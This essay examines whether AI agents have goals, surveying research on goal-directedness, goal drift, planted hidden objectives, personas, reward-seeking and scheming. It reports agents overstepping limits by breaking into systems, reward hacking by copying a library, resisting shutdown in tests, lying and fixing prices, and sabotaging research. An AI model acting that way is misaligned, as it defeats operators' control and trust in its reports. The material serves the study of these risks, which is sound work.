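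Olson is surely right about death and loyalty, for which the essay's evidence was mostly text that the agents had written. Her case against "wanted" is weaker because it assumes that wanting requires sentience, and Gowers's definition drops that requirement. Describing agents as having goals also doesn't have to excuse anyone. The economist Christian Catalini, another critic of Patel, told Axios that there was no evil intent and that the agents were solving the problem people had repeatedly trained them on. He describes the agents as pursuing something but still blames the training.

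The philosopher Maarten Boudry has a more principled objection. *What Does AI Want?* argues that evolved creatures and digital systems have different kinds of goals. An evolved creature's goals are bundles of drives that stay the same across contexts and belong to a self bent on preserving itself, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context, with no self attached. Boudry doesn't think deception requires consciousness. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception is real because the future numbers of the moth's genes depend on whether it works. Once developers have deployed a language model, its future spread doesn't depend in this way on whether it deceives a user, so by this standard it only appears to deceive.

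The distinction gives a good reason not to assume that agents will be greedy or afraid of dying, but there are possibilities besides Boudry's two kinds. Nobody programmed an agent to copy the library it was supposed to recreate. Training reinforced the copying because it scored well, which counts against his claim that these systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them. He also says that a system with no request "will just sit there". That is true before the prompt arrives, but it doesn't describe what the system does during the days of work that may follow. An agent with no self could have a narrow, temporary target and still break into a computer to reach it.

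The Quanta Magazine essay, published in April 2026, before the intrusion, criticised stories in which AI acquires a will to survive. In a well-known one, GPT-4 tricks a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle for it. The essay points out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and helped it when it went off track. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told another story as evidence that a chatbot didn't want its operators to shut it down. The essay traces that behaviour to tests by Apollo Research, in which the model had not come up with its goal itself and testers had instructed it to achieve that goal "at all cost".

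Hinton argued more generally to the essay's author that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that intelligence doesn't work this way in humans. A person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. The essay then uses Di Paolo's view to reject Hinton's argument, because self-preservation must be a system's core goal, not a subgoal.

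The essay conflates two claims here. If Di Paolo is right, a system that protects itself only to finish a task doesn't care about its own existence. But Hinton's argument requires only that an agent identify continued operation as a step towards its task and act accordingly, as a courier might maintain a van just to make deliveries. Mitchell's objection is more damaging because it concerns whether agents will in fact take that step, which experiments can test. Likewise, an agent could keep a way into a system because its task requires one, and its operator could find the account still open a month later, even if the agent never cared whether it stayed open.

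## How is goal-directedness measured in language models?

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour makes sense as a way of bringing about some outcome, and changes when that outcome or the route to it changes. Goal-directedness is easier to study than wanting because it doesn't depend on feeling or being alive. Some researchers compare what a system does with what it would do if it were pursuing a particular outcome. Others look inside the model for traces of the outcome.

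### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the intentional stance into a formula. In its example, a mouse in the middle of a grid can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. The mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get the cheese.

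They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is a choice the agent makes, S is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options. An imaginary agent m pursues the goal, and m(D | S) is the probability that it would make the same choice. Random guessing would give that choice a probability of 1/n, so the difference between the two logarithms is how much better the goal predicts the choice than guessing does. The sum covers all the choices in a task, and E is the average over the situations and choices that come up when the real agent acts.

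The imaginary agent may need to be unskilled, since a clumsy mouse may also be after the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success possible in the task. For each level, they take the most random ("maximum entropy") behaviour that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. They then use the level that best predicts the real agent's behaviour, which is what "max over m" means.

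Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best imaginary mouse does the same, so it gives the real mouse's move a probability of 0.8 on 80% of occasions and 0.2 on the rest. The average logarithm of these probabilities is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For a guesser, the average is log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

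| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time gets little more than a quarter of the top score because a single move of that kind is weak evidence of goal-directedness. Ten such choices would add up to 1.9 nats. Because scores add up across choices, we can't directly compare those from a short task and a long one.

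The bottom rows look odd because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they note that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign in front of the score when the agent does worse than chance. The sign is useful here because an agent that reliably closes accounts and one that reliably opens them are both goal-directed with respect to accounts, but only the one that opens them is a security problem.

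MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that bears on access. Suppose an agent can affect the sales report only through its database account. If we search over all possible preferences about each, the agent will score at least as high for the account as for the report. No amount of data from that setting can show whether the agent wants the account as an end or only as a means to the report. Putting the figures in a shared folder as well helps because it gives the agent a second route to the report.

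The experiments in the paper are small. A simulated agent had to cross a grid of 40 squares to a goal while avoiding a cliff, and its score fell as the experimenters made its moves more random. Its score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though it still behaved optimally, because more behaviours counted as success, which made success less informative. MEG is harder to apply to a language model. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so measuring a model against the text it writes would reveal very little. The researcher has to choose outcomes in the world instead, and must be able to try other behaviours in the same environment, which isn't possible with only a log of past events.

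### Unwillingness and inability

A low MEG score can mean that an agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what each model could do. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

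GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-capability result − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. If random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, then GD is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

Estimating the full-capability result is difficult. In the simplest task, a model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically around 10% of the block's height. The experimenters separately asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true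 heights, picking the two blocks that seemed tallest and recording the height of the resulting tower. The average height shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the tower task as it does when measuring is all it has to do.

The other tasks follow the same pattern. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it must also build the towers. The environment in that task has a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

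Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although the tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and the longer context of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it "should probably" take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

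The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait of a model, at least on tasks involving blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what it was capable of.

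These models had abilities they didn't use, but that doesn't show they were lazy. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity quite effectively. The formula counts only the goal in the prompt, so any competing objective from training shows up as a lack of goal-directedness. For the same reason, a score of 1 isn't always desirable, since a model that could raise money by fraud but declines to would score lower for leaving that capability unused.

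All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a re-run of the block tasks on newer ones. Everitt and colleagues did try models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made them hard to assess. Most of what we know about newer models comes from different tests, many of which examine whether an agent keeps to its goal over time.

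### Goal drift

An agent may start out pursuing its goal and gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the agent had to choose between shares with low emissions and shares with high profits. It then received emails from unhappy investors and news about more profitable rivals, none of which explicitly told it to change its goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

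When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding an instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift in every case. Some of this drift may therefore be a sensible reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager who received a stream of emails from worried pension trustees might also conclude that the job had changed.

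In a second experiment, which is more relevant to access, the agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal, here profit, becomes a final one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The models drifted more through inaction than through action. They failed to sell shares they no longer needed, even when they were buying the right new ones. An agent that opens an account for a task and never closes it would fit this pattern, and we wouldn't need to suppose that it had come to value the account.

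Two further tests suggest why the agents drifted. When the experimenters replaced the profit phase with one token repeated thousands of times, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such messages. The models seem to have been partly copying the pattern of their previous outputs. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

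Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with its record in their context, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. In the hardest version, most of the other models recognised the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

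The inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to order a queue of patients, so the size of the effect depends on the setting. Still, an agent that resumes work from a log or another agent's notes may continue a course of action that its own instructions wouldn't have led it to start. Its behaviour would then be poor evidence of what the model tends to pursue when it starts afresh.

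In other cases an agent departs from its instructions in a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and planted comments in the code that argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first but was breaking it on every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, its behaviour hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted mainly towards privacy and security, though not in every experiment, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes abandoned privacy under pressure. GPT-5 mini lost its goal if we judge it by its instructions, but its behaviour was very predictable if we assume that it favours security.

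*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of test methods, concludes that there is still no agreed criterion for what counts as goal drift, partly because useful agents have to adapt their subgoals as they work.

### Looking inside an agent

An agent that moves away from its target may have a different goal, or it may be wrong about where the target is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, to tell these cases apart. The model tested was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. It was given a complete text map of a grid and had to move one square at a time to a goal.

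The model made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout and not to accidental features of the text. It also handled an instrumental goal, fetching the key when a locked door blocked the way and reaching the goal every time.

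The experimenters then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games in its training data to associate keys with progress. This is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from an agent's interest in passwords or accounts, because a model may go after something that looks like a key simply because keys are usually useful, without planning to use it.

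The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's activations. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, and its best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, which only added up weighted activations, was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The first probe's maps of the grid were blurred, with several squares near the true goal labelled as the goal. After the model had written out its reasoning, this probe's accuracy dropped from about 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to predict. Another probe predicted that move correctly 66% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

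Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% would have been right if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but there are reasons for caution. The real grid accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, averaged over the grid sizes, which was slightly more than the decoded map did. Because there are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, a wrong map will also make some wrong moves look correct by chance. Altering the activations changed the model's behaviour only when the experimenters did it across all layers at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe reads. A more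 basic limitation is that the prompt contained the goal's location, so a probe that recovers it shows only that the model registers where the goal is. The model could also register the position of a wall without aiming for it.

### Planted objectives

Researchers don't know an ordinary model's true objective, so they can't check whether a method has identified it correctly. One remedy is to train a model to have a known objective and see whether other people can discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to favor behaviors that it had learned automated graders used in training tend to overrate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

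*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator tried to uncover the behaviours with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that generate a wide variety of prompts and analyse the replies, though tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped. Behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from invented documents than in those trained on demonstrations.

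These results show that people can sometimes detect an objective that a model doesn't state. We can't tell from them how well the methods would work on an objective that nobody planted, which might be vaguer than one an experimenter wrote down. Several of the AuditBench behaviours could be habits rather than objectives. To show that a model with a secret loyalty is pursuing an objective, an investigator would have to find it promoting the favoured side by different means in different situations.

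### Do stated preferences amount to goals?

An easier way to look for objectives that nobody assigned is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

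They then tested whether a single ranking could account for the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the gap between the two averages equals the combined variation, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that the choices are coherent. A poor fit would mean that the model prefers x to y, y to z and then z to x, or that it answers more or less arbitrarily.

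The fit improved as models became larger, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also ranked intermediate situations roughly by how likely they were to lead to good results, as we would expect if the models valued these situations as means. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

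Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But coherent answers are weaker evidence of goals than they might seem. A model's answers about which of two cities is bigger would also fit a single ranking, and nobody would infer that it was trying to make cities grow. We need to know whether the model acts differently when an outcome it ranks highly is at stake.

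Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first replicated the coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from.

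| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference. The other rows show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it, which rules out the simplest explanations for this result. In the last row, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so a fictional sponsor can affect their work. That effect could come from training against helping with harmful projects, which needn't involve ranking outcomes.

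The plea for effort improved the writing, so it is hard to defend Mazeika and colleagues by arguing that a model trained to do its best every time has nothing extra to give, and that writing quality is therefore an odd place to look for motivation. A more promising defence is that preferences guide some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. Naming a painting to save is also much closer to the original multiple-choice questions than working harder for a reward is. So the rankings probably help predict how a model will choose when someone asks it to. But on this evidence, a model's statement that it would rather continue running than be switched off is a poor guide to whether it would do any work to stay running.

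### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness. They say a score describes how well a system fits the researcher's chosen framework, not a property the system has independently of that framework.

Their main argument is about how finely we describe a goal. We can write a goal as a list of conditions, and adding one more condition makes a slightly different goal. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a wide margin. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and may want it now or later. Behaviour that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one, so we can't tell from a success which list is right. In the database case, an agent's goal might be an up-to-date report, an up-to-date report by Monday,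 or an up-to-date report together with a working account of its own. Only the last goal includes access, but all three could produce the same log.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which nothing the agent does can make a difference. If the grid has no cheese, a mouse searching for it does no better than one wandering about. A stone that craved cheese couldn't move towards it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in all these cases, and no higher score is possible. A searching mouse and a wandering one therefore score the same, which is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal again.

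MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness. We learn nothing about the mouse from a score of zero in a grid without cheese, but we can learn more by adding cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure of Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with such cases, because it compares what an agent does with what that agent is able to achieve. For the stone, full use of its abilities gives the same result as random behaviour, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and there is no score. That seems right, since we shouldn't call the stone either determined or indifferent. The measure also addresses the complaint that weak systems look aimless just because they are weak.

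Everitt and colleagues' measure doesn't help identify a model's goal, because they take the goal from the prompt. A model could score 1 for building a tall tower while also pursuing something else that happened not to interfere. The measure also doesn't help when several agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice after the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows, and the block tasks involve only one agent at a time.

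They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside models. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe could not identify the task from a network's weights. This is a fair reason to doubt that goals can be found in the weights, but it is less relevant to the work of Arghal and colleagues, who examined a single model's activations during a task and recovered useful information.

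Measurements of goal-directedness may still be objective even if they depend on our framework. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the track or to another train, but once we have chosen, the answer isn't up to us. Similarly, a researcher has to choose which outcomes to consider, but the agent's behaviour then determines how well each one predicts what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard come fairly close to this view when they say they are open to treating the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations without defining goals first, but researchers would still have to choose what to vary and record.

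Because of the problem of description, no experiment can establish an agent's goal in every detail. The same is true of people, yet we can still find out whether a colleague wants the job or only the salary, usually by seeing what they do when they can have one without the other. Similarly, an operator worried about lasting access can find out whether an agent keeps an account it no longer needs, without settling whether its goal included finishing the report by Monday.

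## Where do an agent's objectives come from?

An operator who finds that an agent has kept an account it no longer needs will want to know why, because the cause determines how to prevent it from recurring. There are several possible explanations, and they make different predictions. Something in the prompt may have led the agent to keep the account, the model may be continuing the behaviour of a kind of character who keeps accounts, or keeping accounts open may have helped it score well in training.

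| Source of the objective | What should change the behaviour | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Editing or deleting the relevant text | Using another model that follows instructions equally well |
| Role | Giving the model a different character to play in the same task | Rewording the task for the same character |
| Reinforcement training | Retraining, or a situation unlike those in training | Minor changes to the prompt or the character |

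### Instructions

An objective that comes from an instruction lasts as long as that instruction stays in the model's context. If a user changes "keep the sales report up to date" to "archive the sales report", the agent should act differently at its next step, although its weights are the same.

Text can also set limits on how an agent pursues its objective. The models in the July 2026 intrusion had the short, generic kind of system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than one percent of its earlier level when the model had the harness and system prompt that customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. If the model valued breaking into systems for its own sake, we wouldn't expect changing the prompt and harness to have such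 a large effect. But OpenAI changed both together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the prompt.

Nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face, either. Their instructions gave them the objective of solving the test, but the idea of breaking in to do it came from somewhere else.

Whether a model acts on an instruction also depends on its training. A model trained only to predict text might continue "Keep the weekly sales report up to date" with the next item on a manager's to-do list. After later training has taught it to respond as an assistant would, it treats the sentence as a task. So even when we can trace an objective to a line in the prompt, we still have to explain why the model acts on that line and how it chooses its methods.

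### Characters learned from human writing

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, and two co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, when it pleads not to be switched off, it is producing what a character would say, and there need not be anything behind the character that wants to survive. They didn't find this very reassuring, since an agent playing a character that fights for its life could do as much harm as a person really fighting for theirs.

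*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into an account of how training produces an assistant. In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By learning to predict an enormous amount of such text, a model learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to say that the Assistant has goals, just as David does, even if it is risky to say the same of the model that simulates them both.

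Newport also explains the July intrusion by starting from plausible text, but concludes that there is no hidden agenda. The persona account suggests that producing plausible text can require an agenda, because a model has to keep track of what a determined engineer is trying to achieve to write convincingly what the engineer would do next.

The best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task has surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began expressing desires to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad change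 doesn't appear, even though the model learns from essentially the same code. Marks and colleagues compare training with these explicit requests to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside models. In GPT-4o, they identified a pattern of activity that increased after this sort of training and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened the pattern and less when they suppressed it.

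The role a model plays can affect its behaviour even when the task stays the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a fictional scenario much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, presumably because Anthropic's safety training had shaped the Claude character more than other AI characters. By the same reasoning, an agent in a simulated hacking contest might leave itself a way back into a system because intruders in its training text do, while an agent playing a conscientious contractor might close its account because such contractors give up their access when they finish a job.

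But the persona account can explain too much. Human writing contains so many kinds of characters that, after an agent has done something, we can usually find one who would have done it. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying and failing to portray a character with contradictory traits. That may be true, but an account that can explain odd behaviour as a failed portrayal is difficult to refute. It is more convincing when it makes a prediction that other accounts don't, as in the experiments with insecure code.

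Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. A model might run the character much as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. It might also have its own aims and play the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Behaviour alone often can't show which is true. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The instruction supplied the aim of profit, but either imitation of a ruthless fictional character or training that rewarded good results would explain the methods.

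### Does training with reward make a model seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained to earn reward will not necessarily want reward, because reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press probably strengthens computations about rubbish, such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, pick it up". The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it.

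If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

Turner argues that training selects as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward as it does for getting reward. This is a reply to the common objection that training should produce agents that aim for reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but didn't produce people whose main aim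 is to do so.

Turner defines a reward optimiser strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't do both. The OpenAI agent that copied a software library earned a reward it shouldn't have, but nobody gave it that choice. It may have sought the reward or a library that passed the tests. Reward hacking is therefore weak evidence of reward optimisation, though people often treat the two as the same.

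The argument is less persuasive for language models than for the robot. It depends partly on the agent starting with no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests, and it may already reason about what a grader is likely to check. If that reasoning leads to a higher score, training will strengthen it. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model.

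### Motives that would score equally well

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat reward-seeking as one of several possible results of training. In their model, a pattern of computation gains influence over an AI's behaviour to the extent that training strengthens it because of the behaviour it causes. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The model is meant to predict behaviour, so it doesn't require anything inside the network to look like a motive.

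They consider a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by getting a good score from another model. Several kinds of agent could do as well as possible in this training:

- A reward-seeker writes the code that will score best because it will score best.
- A schemer has some other long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and scores well so that it will still have influence after training.
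- A bundle of narrower motives and habits (a "kludge", in the post) covers the situations that come up, with one habit for passing tests, another for pleasing the reviewer and so on.

These agents might write identical code throughout training and behave very differently afterwards. A reward-seeker would have a reason to keep a database account only if it thought a grader would approve. A schemer would have a standing reason to keep it, because many kinds of access are useful for almost any long-term aim. An agent with a set of habits might keep the account in settings like those where an open account once helped, and close it everywhere else.

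Mallen and Shlegeris class reward-seekers as one kind of fitness-seeker, an agent that pursues something closely connected to being selected. Another kind might care about its influence on the deployed model's behaviour rather than its score. Developers could sometimes tell the two apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, but an agent that cared about its later influence would decline, because developers would try to remove the harmful tendency if they saw it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take other fitness-seeking motives seriously, and that these carry different risks.

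If several motives score equally well, other factors determine which one training produces. A general motive such as reward-seeking may be simpler to represent than a large collection of habits. A great many long-term aims could lead to scheming, which might make a schemer more likely. But training may favour an agent that simply aims for a good score, because it needs less reasoning than one that has to work out how the score would eventually help it make paperclips. These factors are all hard to quantify.

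Mallen and Shlegeris also think that current models stay fairly close to the behaviour they learned from text, because reinforcement learning never explores every way of scoring well. A model may fail to cheat simply because it never tried cheating during training. Roles could therefore shape a model's behaviour more than a pure selection argument would suggest. The motives that developers intended could also persist, even though an agent that faithfully follows instructions will score below one that cheats whenever the grader rewards cheating.

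The case for bundles of habits depends on how varied training is. In an unfamiliar task, narrow habits may not help, and a general strategy that does help will gain influence. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, a few habits might be enough. I find a bundle of habits the most natural reading of current agents, since they often behave well in one setting and badly in another. The bundle could include a fairly general tendency to seek reward. The follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits an important possibility, that an agent might reflect on its motives and change them.

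Access could also become an end in itself in a simpler way, without any scheming by the agent, if the designer accidentally rewards a means to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want with what they believe will help bring it about. Suppose a designer thinks a reporting agent will always need a working database login and gives it a few points for having one. Training will then reinforce keeping the login, even when the figures are available in a shared folder.

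### Measuring reward-seeking

To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers have to separate what the grader rewards from what other people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this for OpenAI models by changing what the models believed about their graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect a model's behaviour.

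The researchers trained models further on invented news articles, academic papers and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as established facts. They did this instead of describing the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the description or might recognise it as a test. When they tried something similar with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

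They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and leadership opposes it − rate of style f when the grader opposes f and leadership prefers it

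If 70% of the first copy's programs use the style and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without the opposing authority, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users wanted it too, or just because the documents mentioned it.

The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a run that trained it for capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader increased during the run. The models' preferences between other authorities changed relatively little, so they hadn't just become more responsive to authority.

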